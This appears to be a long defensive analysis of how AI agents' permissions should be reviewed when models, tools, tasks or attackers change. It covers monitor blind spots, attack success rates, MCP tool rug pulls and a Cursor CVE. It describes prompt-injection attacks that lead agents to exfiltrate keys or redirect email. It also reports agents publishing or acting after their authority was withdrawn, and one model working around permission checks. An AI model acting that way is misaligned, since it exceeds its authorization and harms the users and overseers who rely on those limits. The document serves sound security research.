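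Zhang and Zhang construct a case to show that the guarantee fails when the monitor lacks an adequate picture. A coding agent may read a repository, edit its source and run tests, and it has no network tool. The harness then reloads its configuration with a new network service and doesn't notify the monitor. The agent runs the tests with their output directed to the new server. The monitor applies its rules correctly to an outdated list of tools, classifies the command as a local test run and allows it, and data leaves the company. The agent can do this repeatedly. For the repository agent, the test machine's network limits (assumption R7) would block the leak unless the server's address was on the approved list, because they apply regardless of the monitor's list of tools.

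The theorem is weaker than its name may suggest, because it limits individual effects but not the flow of information between them. Reading a salary and then requesting a web page with the salary in its address are two separate effects, and the documentation agent's owners had approved both kinds. The theorem could therefore hold through all five changes while the agent acquired everything it needed to steal data. The theorem also does not establish that an action serves the user's purpose, so pushing a bad fix to a permitted branch is not a violation.

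### Six classes of change

A team writing an envelope needs to know what kinds of change to look for. Zhang and Zhang offer six overlapping classes of change as a checklist of what to reconsider. A change in one of these classes does not automatically call for a new approval.

Control state covers whatever selects the agent's actions: the model, instructions, skills, persistent memory and harness code. The repository agent's control state changes when the team installs a new model version, which breaks R6, or when an engineer adds an instruction telling the agent to fix related bugs without waiting for an assignment. The suggested response is to measure the changed agent again and to continue only if that kind of change has already been approved.

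Capability covers tools, services, network access and credentials. The push tool might gain an option to delete branches, or an engineer might broaden the agent's token. Comparing lists of tools would reveal the new option, but not the broader token or a change in the software behind a remote tool. The team should reassess what effects the agent can cause, then either reduce its authority or request a grant of limited scope.

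Delegation gives some of the agent's authority to another agent. If the repository agent starts a subagent to write tests and the subagent inherits its environment, the subagent also gets the token, although nobody evaluated it for pushing code. Permission to create a subagent doesn't imply that the subagent should have all of its parent's access. This subagent only needs to edit and run test files, so the monitor should withhold the right to push.

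A change of task or phase is a move from one stage of the work to another with different consequences, such as from inspecting code to editing it. For this kind of change, the model's recommendation is to tie permissions to a phase and set explicit conditions for entering the next one.

Trust context changes when content the agent has read begins to steer its later work. For example, a comment on an issue might say the test suite needs a certain setup script. If the agent reads the comment once, it affects one task. If the agent saves the advice to memory, whoever wrote the comment can influence every later push, even though the model and tools look the same. The team should track where remembered content came from, restrict what the agent may save, and review saved content before the agent takes actions with serious effects.

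Enforcement covers changes to the controls. An administrator might turn off the merge review in R7 to get a release out, or store the list of approved network addresses in a file that the agent can edit. The second change is worse because it lets the agent loosen its own limits, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The paper proposes blocking protected actions until someone with higher authority than the agent has made or confirmed the change.

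These classes do not correspond exactly to the conditions that a security analysis assumes, and two of the repository agent's assumptions have no class of their own. If the company lets customers file issues, R2 fails, but no content has yet entered the agent's memory and no tool has changed. The closest class is trust context, but a team that applied its definition literally would miss the change. If an engineer sets up a deployment job that starts from the agent's branches, R5 fails. The theorem's guarantee no longer holds, because the monitor now admits pushes without accounting for this new effect. The change happened in a build system, which none of the six classes covers.

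### When only the task moves on

The most awkward case for existing methods is one in which nothing about the agent changes, so a system that looks for changes in the agent misses it. For example, the repository agent spends an hour editing and testing in its own workspace, where its mistakes can affect only its own copy. When it is ready to push, its model, instructions, tools and token are still the same, but the push will alter a branch that other people use.

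The same difficulty arises when a task ends. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a token can remain unexpired after the task that justified it is complete, and that a call that was valid as the first step may not be valid as the fiftieth. It proposes tracking the task's lifetime as well as the token's.

*Lingering Authority* (2026) describes how this could work for a coding agent passing a timeout setting from one source file to another. At the start, the agent can use only the first file, its test and the test program. When it asks for the packaging notes, which are irrelevant to the task, its permissions do not change. When it asks for the second file, the system grants access by activating a rule that the task's owner wrote in advance, then withdraws that access once that part of the work is finished. The agent can request an existing rule but cannot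 create one, much as it can request authority within B but cannot enlarge B.

Tying permissions to phases requires something to recognize which phase the agent is in. In general, that takes a judgement about what the agent is trying to do, which Zhang and Zhang separate from the checks that software can do mechanically. Pushing code is easy to handle because a push is a different type of effect from a test run. The team can leave it out of P_0 and set a condition for adding it, and the monitor doesn't have to understand the task. Phases that use the same effect are harder to tell apart. Suppose the repository agent first pushes a sketch of a fix for discussion and later pushes the version intended for merging. Both pushes update the same branch in the same way, so only a person or another model could tell which phase the agent has reached.

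### Simpler rules and what they miss

Existing systems also have rules for when a permission survives a change, and these are usually simpler. The table below applies four such rules and the envelope to changes in the repository agent.

| Rule | New model | New option in the push tool's definition | Testing gives way to pushing | Typo corrected in the harness code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session-wide access | Grant continues | Grant continues | Grant continues | Grant continues |
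| Approval of every protected action | Person decides at next action | Person decides at next action | Person decides | Person decides at next action |
| Exact state hash | Grant ends | Grant ends | Grant ends, if the hash covers the phase | Grant ends |
| Tool-manifest binding | Grant continues | Grant ends | Grant continues | Grant continues |
| Transition envelope | Team decides in advance | Team decides in advance | Team decides in advance | Team decides in advance |

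Once session-wide access is granted, it is never reconsidered. It also places no limit on the agent's effects, so the theorem is trivially true because every possible effect is allowed.

If every action needs approval, a person must decide each time whether to permit it. This is the strictest rule on paper, but it depends on people reading what they approve, and the test Willison reported suggests that many do not. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that frequent requests lead users to grant broad permissions that the system remembers, which brings back the problem the requests were meant to solve.

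An exact state hash is a short code computed from an agent's complete state, so any change to that state produces a different code. But an agent with a memory changes its state every time it learns something, so permissions tied to the hash would rarely last a full working day.

Tool-manifest binding ends a grant when the agent's list of tools changes. It takes little effort, and software can do it without judgement. It does not detect new models, memories, subagents, phases or weakened controls, so it suits a team that has another way of noticing those.

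The table leaves out earned autonomy, in which an agent gets more freedom as it builds up a good record, because it works differently. Several companies and industry bodies recommend this approach. Zhang and Zhang accept it below a fixed ceiling but reject it when performance can raise the ceiling. If an agent can reach an unsupervised final stage through its own conduct, an attacker in control of it could behave well until it is promoted, so the guarantee on the first day is only as strong as the guarantee at the final stage. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about agents that retain what worked. Success on a task is evidence that a method was useful there, but it does not permit the agent to use the method more widely.

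The argument holds for attackers, but it may be too strict as general advice. Most organizations also want to know how likely an agent is to make mistakes, and a long record helps them estimate that. A team can address both concerns by having a person review the record after six good months and decide whether to issue a new grant.

The envelope looks best in the table partly because each of its cells depends on work that someone else must do. The team has to write the list, and the list can fail even when every entry is sensible. In the paper's example, an agent may add a dependency and may edit a configuration file. Either change is harmless alone, but together they might open a route to the network. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and regard it as the main problem their model does not solve. As a partial remedy, they have the monitor estimate, before each protected action,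 everything the agent could now reach.

### Evidence that is valid but no longer applies

Under an envelope, a change is either allowed or not allowed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, by Mehdi Shajari, instead determines which of the reasons for the permission a change has removed.

The central distinction is between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies. A test report is valid if it is authentic and has not expired. It applies if the present situation meets the conditions under which the test was run. Suppose the repository agent's team measured how well the agent resisted planted instructions, using the current model and issues written by colleagues. If the model changes, the report is still valid but no longer applies, because it describes a different agent. The report also stops applying if customers can now file issues, even if the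 agent is the same. The distinction therefore covers this second case, which the six classes handle poorly, as long as someone recorded who could write issues during the test.

Evidence that is valid and applicable supports claims about the agent, such as that it resists instructions planted by repository members. A policy determines how much authority those claims justify, up to a ceiling set by the responsible person. When a condition changes, the system uses a dependency map to find the evidence that relied on it, then reassesses the claims and authority based on that evidence.

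Shajari separates changes that require re-evaluation from changes that alter authority. Many changes do neither. A change is authorization-relevant if it could affect the evidence, a claim, a policy condition or an approval already given, and the system must then check its consequences. The change is also authority-material if, after the check, the agent is allowed to do more, less or something different. For the repository agent, a new model version is authorization-relevant. If the team has already tested that version and the results support the same claims, the agent keeps the same authority and the change is not authority-material.

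A change can also leave the agent's general authority alone but cancel one particular action. In the paper's example, a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and the compliance department has given an $8,000 order the clearance it needs. If compliance then withdraws the clearance, the agent's limit is still $10,000, but this order should not go through. Similarly, a maintainer might take an issue away from the repository agent just before it pushes the fix.

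### The order from epoch 41

A new decision, even a correct one, comes too late to stop an action that was approved earlier and is already on its way to being carried out. The model therefore gives each version of an agent's authority a number, called the authority epoch. The number goes up only when the authority itself changes, and every approved action carries the number under which it was approved.

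In the paper's example, the system approves an order under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. A worker that checks the epoch rejects the order because it was approved under epoch 41. Without that check, the worker would submit the order anyway. The agent can ask again, but the new request must go through the whole decision under epoch 42. No one edited a policy or revoked a token, so a system that monitors only those events would have let the order through.

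The agent has a single epoch number, which advances if its trading limit falls, so even pending actions unrelated to the limit have to be approved again. The number does not advance when the clearance is withdrawn, because the agent's authority stays the same. Shajari proposes a second counter for such cases but has not built it.

A short gap also remains between checking the number and completing the action. If the authority changes after the worker has checked but before an outside broker accepts the order, the stale order still goes through. Closing the gap requires the check and the action to happen in a single step, with cooperation from the system that carries out the action. Santos-Grueiro built this for code repositories, with a service that checks the grant in the same indivisible operation that updates the branch. Where approvals and resources belong to different services, his design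 issues a short-lived, single-use permit, which can still remain valid briefly after the approval is withdrawn.

The two approaches would give different results when the repository agent moves to a new model version. Under an envelope that does not list new models, the grant stops and a person has to act. Under Shajari's rule, the system looks for evidence about the new version and may continue without interruption. This is more convenient, but it relies on test reports that state their conditions fully. Where those conditions are unclear, an envelope is safer because it stops the grant after any change the team did not foresee, provided that the monitor detects the change.

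### How far the evidence goes

Zhang and Zhang report no measurements, but they list what a first study should record: how often old grants persist after a change, how often the agent then causes effects outside its original limits, how often harmless changes suspend a grant, and how often users have to approve again. The last two rates would determine whether such a system is practical to use, but the paper addresses them only by argument.

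Shajari built a prototype and tested it in a simulated trading system. In one test, the agent and its credentials stayed the same while the market moved into conditions that the evidence did not cover. The agent lost its permission to trade live and its maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, but it regained its authority when the market returned to covered conditions. In another test, Shajari applied two policies to the same facts. One withdrew live trading and the other kept it with a $5,000 limit, so the agent's authority depended on the policy as well as the evidence. Changing the color theme of a dashboard had no effect. An order from epoch 1, presented after the system had moved to epoch 2, never reached the simulated broker.

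These tests show that the software follows its own rules. Shajari devised the rules, wrote the software and chose the scenarios, and has patent applications pending on related ideas. The tests did not compare the software with a well-designed existing system, such as one that uses short-lived approvals and re-evaluates them when certain events occur. They also delivered each change directly to the control software, so they could not show how often a monitor in a working company would miss a change.

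Santos-Grueiro found evidence that the problem is real by giving five models office tasks and changing the authorization midway. The instructions said that the agent could act only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. With no protection in place, each model ran 36 trials without notice of the change and 36 with a notice saying what had changed. Without the notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of the 36 without authority and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With it, those figures fell to 1 and 0. Two weaker models also improved, Gemma 4 from 34 to 10 and Qwen2.5 from 26 to 15, but still often acted without authority. In many of the trials without a notice, the agent had no way to find out about the change, but the models also missed changes that their ordinary tools would have revealed.

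A coding experiment in the same study resembles the repository agent's case. Agents fixed a bug, ran the tests and published the result, but while they worked, the experimenter withdrew permission to publish to production without telling them. Three capable models published anyway in all 12 runs in which the service checked only the state of the code. When the service also checked the permission at the moment of writing, none published to production, and in 11 of 12 runs the agents published to a test environment instead, as their instructions allowed. A refusal therefore need not stop the work if the agent has been told about a permitted alternative. The results also suggest that telling a capable agent about a change helps a lot, but that a team can't rely on the agent to check for changes itself.

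Both formal models leave two jobs to the people who deploy them, the first of which is observing changes. An unreported change cannot advance an epoch or cause an envelope to suspend anything. For the repository agent, the changes to report include whatever the build engineers do to its branches. Acting on a report takes little time by comparison. In Shajari's prototype, recalculating an agent's authority took about four millionths of a second, although this was measured with a different configuration and didn't include gathering evidence. Reports can also mislead. A test result may not predict behavior if the agent can tell that it is being tested, and an attacker who can't gain authority may still send enough false alarms to stop the agent from working.

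The second job is choosing the ceiling, B. If B is too high, the theorem guarantees little, and if it is too low, the agent keeps stopping. Neither paper offers a method for setting it. The repository agent's team can derive most of the ceiling from R4 and R7, since the token, the branch rules and the network limits already define a set of possible effects. The user of an assistant that handles email, calendar and purchases would have to say in advance what it may never do. Any ceiling that user thought to set would probably still have allowed the email deletion that went wrong in Anthropic's example.

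## What attack experiments show about changed models, tools and attackers

When the repository agent moves to a new model, its team has to decide whether the old approval is still valid. The usual evidence is an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which planted text gets an agent to do what the attacker wants. A rate measured under one set of conditions can be badly wrong under another, so the most useful experiments change one condition at a time to show which premises of a security analysis the rate depends on.

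### A stronger attacker, with nothing else changed

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often against a fixed list of known attacks. When the attacker could adapt to each defense and had plenty of computing power, most of the rates rose above 90%. For one defense, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96% on the same kind of agent tasks. The most resistant of four filters still let through 71% of attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, and human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

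Some of these attackers had help that an outsider might lack, such as the confidence score of the filter they were attacking, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. But a team that had let an agent read strangers' text because almost no attacks got past a filter in earlier tests would no longer have that reason, even though its own systems hadn't changed. This result matters less for the two example agents, because the documentation server and the repository host enforce the main limits in D7 and R7.

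Many of the older attacks have since stopped working. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and have up to 320 tries per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker could alter one tool result and had to make the model call a tool that the user's task did not need. The researchers varied both the model behind the attacking agents and the model under attack. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model under attack resisted the attacker.

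| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

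A team that tested Gemini 4 Argon against the weaker attacker would have recorded a perfect score. When the attacker was a copy of Gemini 4 Argon with more tries, it succeeded in a third of the scenarios. Such a test result can therefore go out of date without any change to the deployment if someone releases a better model for attackers to use, and the team's logs will not record that release.

Attackers also improve by reusing what worked in earlier scenarios. When the strongest attacker started with no stored strategies, it failed to break Gemini 3.8 Flash in 35% of scenarios after 150 tries. When it could store what worked and use it in later scenarios, it failed in only 5%. Showing a weaker attacker the model's written reasoning lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance from 73% to 61%, so a team makes its agent easier to attack if it starts posting the agent's reasoning in a ticket queue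 that outsiders can read.

These figures overstate the danger to a deployed Gemini agent because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defenses that Google runs outside the model and chose harmless goals, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session, which gave the model no suspicious action to notice. In a smaller test with those defenses on and openly malicious goals, a version of the attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries against the weakest of the four Gemini models. That test also used a different attacking model and different tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the defenses.

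### Changing the model

Premise R6 is that the repository agent runs the model version the team tested. The largest public comparison of models suggests that this premise is worth including, because attack success rates differed widely between models. In a competition held by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) stresses that every model was hijacked at least once and that resistance did not vary consistently with capability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85%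 on a test of hard science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

The participants did not know which model they were attacking, which removes one source of bias. But they could choose where to spend their effort, so small differences between models mean little.

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. If a team moves to a less robust model to save money, existing attacks will probably work on it immediately. Testing a robust new model with attacks collected from weaker ones will produce a low success rate, but that rate is a poor measure of how well the model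 resists attacks aimed at it.

In the same replay, 30% of the attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with its reasoning step on and 35% with it off. The gap is modest, but R6 would not cover this change, because a team that turns off reasoning to cut costs is still running "the same model" by R6's wording.

Developers now publish injection results for new models in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. OpenAI's August figures for the Sol version of GPT-5.6, as given in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, are about 0.05% for direct attacks by a user and 3.77% for instructions hidden in content. The second rate, about 75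 times the first, is the relevant one for an agent that reads other people's text. These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies, since each ran its own attacks on its own tasks.

Even within one company, a newer model is not necessarily better in every respect. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, calls it the company's most robust model on the external injection benchmark, but also reports that the model accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Monitoring also caught the model working around broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If the repository agent moved to this model, the team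 would have better evidence about planted instructions but worse evidence about R1, because a comment saying that a maintainer has already approved the release might be more likely to persuade the agent.

An average can also hide a weakness. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models, rather than agents with tools, on documents with planted instructions and found mean attack success rates from 10.7% to 89.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest mean. Four kinds of attack succeeded against it at most 5% of the time, so it must have been much weaker against some other kind to average 10.7%.

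### One attempt and many

A rate per attempt says little until someone estimates how many attempts an attacker will get. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
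|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Cutting the rate tenfold therefore buys a team about ten times as many attempts before the same chance of a breach.

Treating repeated attack attempts as independent is a strong assumption. Suppose an agent does 100 kinds of task, and attacks always succeed on one kind and never on the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who can reach only one kind of task, picked at random, has a 1% chance of succeeding within one attempt and the same 1% chance within 100.

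Measured success rates do not always match the formula for independent attempts. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found attempts close to independent on one small open model, with a cumulative success rate of 86.1% after 3 attempts and 99.6% after 10. When the same text was simply resent, the rate after 10 attempts fell to 93.6%. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that rate by about the eighth, so presumably some scenarios were easy to break and others very hard. Even so, the single-attempt figure understates a persistent attacker's success rate by a factor of more than four.

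In the Gemini experiment, attackers did better than the formula predicts. They broke 13% of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios in the first 150 tries and 34% after 320. If the chance of success per try had stayed constant, they would have broken about 26% after 320. With only 100 scenarios, luck may explain part of the gap, but attackers who share notes should improve as they go.

For these reasons, looking for a rate measured over many attempts is better than calculating one. In an earlier post, CAISI likewise suggests that repeated attempts may give more realistic results, and advises looking at rates for particular tasks as well as the average.

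The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on the deployment. Under R2, only members of the private repository can write issues, and a colleague who filed a hundred hostile ones would stand out. If the company lets customers file issues, an attacker can make many attempts from several accounts and, if the agent replies, can learn from each failure. Reviewers who checked only whether the new contributors were trustworthy would miss this increase in the number of attempts and the chance to learn from them.

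### Changing the tools

Isolating the effect of a tool requires testing one model on the same task and the same planted text, with and without that tool. Published comparisons between settings come close, but they change several things at once. Claude Opus 4.6 was often breached through a graphical interface, but it resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards. The tasks were different, though, and the graphical tests also had extended reasoning switched on. The effect of safeguards is easier to assess because the graphical tests ran with and without them. Safeguards lowered the breach rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

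In Gray Swan's competition, attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that called tools, 3.13% against agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.51% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, which may resemble what the models saw in safety training, so the lower rate for coding agents doesn't show that the repository agent is safe. The order also varied by model. Attacks succeeded more often on computer use than on tool calls against both Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% versus 0.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% versus 8.9%).

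The Gemini experiment supports a firmer conclusion about tools, because every attack in it targeted a tool that the user's task did not require. Without those tools, every attack would have failed, whatever the model did. This is the practical argument for D3. Planted text cannot make the documentation agent push while it has no push tool. Adding the tool raises the chance from zero to a level that depends on how vulnerable the model is.

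Removing spare tools is only a partial defense, because an attack can also use tools the agent needs. In Gray Swan's scenarios, the harmful action was related to the agent's existing task. For instance, a coding agent asked to fix a bug might insert a backdoor instead. The repository agent needs its push tool, so the team has to keep the tool and limit where it can push.

### Accumulated memory and skills

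Some agents save notes or turn methods that worked into reusable skills. Tests before launch are run while such an agent's memory is still empty. Chen and colleagues report that experience from harmless tasks, with no attacker involved, reduced safety in studies of agents that browse the web and agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. One possible reason is that the agent saves methods that worked without recording the conditions under which they were acceptable.

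Suppose the repository agent once skipped a slow test with a maintainer's permission and saved "skip the slow test" in its memory as a useful step. Its next hundred pushes would then get less testing. R1 to R7 would not show this change because none of them mentions memory.

Repair is harder to demonstrate than attack because one successful run proves that an attack works, but proof of recovery has to cover every place from which the stored influence could return. For example, deleting a bad note doesn't remove a skill the agent has already written from it. In a pool of 683 papers, Chen and colleagues found little evidence on repairing such derived material, or on what happens once a repaired agent starts learning again.

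This finding shows the direction of the effect, but its size will differ from one agent to another. A team can measure it with fairly little effort by keeping a second copy of the agent with the same model, tools and settings but an empty memory, and running the same attacks on both copies every few months. If the attacks succeed more often against the working copy, its accumulated memory is the likely cause.

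### From a requested action to actual harm

Attack studies count different events as a success. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent requested the right tool with the right inputs, even if nothing happened afterwards. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents...*, argue for separating an attempt at a risky action, its execution and the resulting harm. For example, an agent may run code that tries to download malware, but the code does nothing if the machine lacks the download program it calls.

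Harm can also occur without showing in the results. In one example from Fu and colleagues, an agent editing a document runs a script with an innocent name. The script creates an unauthorized directory, and a later cleanup step deletes it. The logs show an ordinary script, and the machine looks clean at the end. The researchers built a test system that detects this violation by checking the relevant files while the agent works. Using 800 attack tasks and eight harnesses, they found that agents still behaved insecurely with strong defenses in place.

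In most of Gray Swan's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also kept it out of its final reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those met the other conditions, which gives the published 8.5%. About 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions met those conditions, so its published 0.5% implies harmful actions in around 2% of attempts. A team that worries mainly about damage should use the higher figures, because harm such as deleted data occurs whether or not the user notices.

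A low attack success rate may even mean that the model is too weak to carry out the attack. At two of the six attack levels in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, only 58% and 50% of the small model's outputs were usable tool calls, and the rest showed no sign of refusal. A more capable model might have completed the calls, so an upgrade could remove a protection that the team did not know it had.

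To illustrate the three stages with invented numbers, suppose planted text makes the repository agent request a malicious push in 1% of cases, the host accepts half of those pushes, and reviewers merge one in ten of the accepted pushes. Harm then follows in 0.05% of cases (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1). If R5 fails because a deployment job starts from the agent's branches, every accepted push can do harm without a merge. The rate of harm rises tenfold to 0.5%, but a test of the model would still find malicious requests in 1% of cases.

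### Whether falling rates justify fewer reviews

No public benchmark includes a particular company's token, branch rules or contributors. Gray Swan's competition let attackers see the conversation and the exact action they had to cause, and it left out the filters that many products use, so its attack success rates are probably higher than those in most deployments. It also allowed only one planted text and one turn, so it may understate what a patient attacker can do over several turns.

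The measured success rate can vary enormously with the choice of attacks. In an earlier competition, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* recorded 1.8 million attacks on 22 models and over 60,000 successes, or about 3%. Attacks from a benchmark built from that data succeeded against the tested agents nearly 100% of the time. The choice of tasks also affects results. Xiang and colleagues point out that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a popular benchmark, require an agent to change its plan or policy along the way. A defense that forbids such changes will appear to barely reduce an agent's usefulness on AgentDojo, but may make it fail at ordinary debugging.

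Supporters of fewer reviews can point to large improvements on comparable attacks. In Gray Swan's replay, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against its predecessor. The attack success rate for coding in Anthropic's system cards dropped by a factor of five between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If every model update waits six weeks for a full review, the agent runs on the weaker model in the meantime, which makes the company less safe. Successful attacks on the best models now also take a very capable attacker many tries, and few criminals would make that effort against an agent that can only search documentation.

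The argument for continuing to review often is that attackers also improve. Gemini 4 Argon went from a perfect score to failing a third of its scenarios when only the attacker and its budget changed. Gray Swan has had to repeat its competition, running it six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one can "solve" before moving on. Companies also tend to give better models more to do. If the attack success rate falls to a fifth but the agent reads five times as much untrusted text, the expected number of successful attacks stays about the same, and each may do more harm if the agent has gained new permissions.

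Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different reviews. Falling attack success rates are a good reason to review model updates quickly where something outside the model limits the harm, as R4 and R7 do for the repository agent. A short test against current attacks, with many attempts, would then usually be enough. The falling rates are a poor reason to skip a review when contributors, tools or consequences change, because they don't measure who can now write to the issue tracker or what a push can now trigger. Attackers also improve without any change inside the company, so an agent whose approval relies on the model's resistance needs a fresh test from time to time, even if the agent never changes.

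## Detecting changes in tools and permissions

Someone has to notice a change before it can prompt a new review of a policy. R3 depends on the assumption that the repository agent's tool definitions have not changed since approval. This is one of the easier assumptions to check, because the definitions are text that software can compare with an earlier copy. Permissions are harder to check, and the behavior of a third party's server is harder still.

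### How an approved tool changes

Suppose the documentation agent gets its search tool from a supplier's MCP server. During setup, the harness requests the tool list, and an administrator reads and approves the definitions. Weeks later the harness requests the list again, and the server returns a different definition under the same name. If the harness hasn't kept the old text, it passes the new definition to the model under the old approval, even though the administrator never read it.

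Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes an attack it calls a rug pull, in which a server operator gets a clean tool description approved and then adds malicious instructions to it. Users may not see these instructions, because many harnesses show them only a simplified description, while the model reads the whole text. Invariant compares this to the Python Package Index, a public collection of software, where attackers can upload a package and later add harmful code.

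The two experiments in that report used tool descriptions that were malicious from the start. Invariant connected Cursor, an AI code editor, to a server offering a tool that supposedly added numbers. In the first experiment, Cursor's agent read the user's private login keys and passed them to the tool as an input. The confirmation window didn't show the full input. In the second, the adding tool's description told the agent how to use an email tool from another, trusted server. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

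In the second experiment, the agent doesn't have to call the malicious tool for the attack to work. If the supplier of a minor test tool rewords its definition, the new text could affect how the repository agent uses its push tool. A reviewer who checks only what the changed tool can do would miss this effect.

An attacker could exploit a related flaw in Cursor without deceiving the model. Cursor reads a project file that lists MCP servers and the commands that start them. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor asked for approval the first time an entry appeared, but tied that approval to the entry's name. Anyone who could edit the file could later replace the harmless command, and Cursor would run the new one without asking again whenever the developer opened the project. The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on July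 16, 2025, and Cursor released a fix on July 29. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) rates its severity at 7.2 out of 10. In early August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation.

To use this flaw, an attacker needed write access either to the victim's files or to a branch the victim was using. The repository agent can write to branches, so someone who hijacked it before the fix could have edited the project file on a branch. They could then have run commands on the computer of any developer who had approved the entry and later opened that branch. R5's claim that a bad push does nothing until a person merges it would have been false, because the attack didn't need a merge. The cause would have been a program on the developers' own machines, and there was no obvious reason to cover that program in the agent's security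 analysis.

### What the protocol leaves to the harness

The MCP specification requires the user's consent before an agent invokes any tool. But *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) points out that the specification states it cannot enforce this requirement and leaves enforcement to the harness. The paper adds that the protocol has no way to limit consent to particular inputs or withdraw a permission already given. The paper was written in May, two months before the current version of the specification came out.

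The protocol lets a server announce that its tools have changed. In an example in Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, the client (the part of the harness that talks to the server) receives the notice and fetches the list again. This gives the agent an up-to-date list but doesn't require anyone to approve the changes. The notice also has to come from the server itself, and an operator planning a rug pull has no reason to send one.

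Some software ignores these notices. A user complained on Cursor's forum that the command-line version of Cursor did not fetch new tools until the session restarted. This delay helps security by keeping the tools fixed during a session, but the next session still starts with whatever list the server then returns.

The July version also affects when a harness should check for changes. The protocol no longer has sessions or an opening handshake, and the tool list no longer varies between connections (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes). The harness should therefore compare tool definitions with the approved ones every time it fetches the list. It may not fetch the list often, because clients can now reuse a stored copy for as long as the server permits (Model Context Protocol, 2026, release candidate announcement). While the stored copy is in use, the model reads the approved definition,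 but the server may already be running different code.

### Pinning a definition

Invariant recommends pinning tools with a hash of each approved definition. When a tool is approved, the harness puts its name, description and input format in a fixed order, then computes and stores their hash. It repeats the calculation whenever it fetches the tool list. If the hashes match, the harness passes the definition to the model. If they differ, or if a tool has no stored hash, the harness withholds the tool and shows a reviewer the old and new text.

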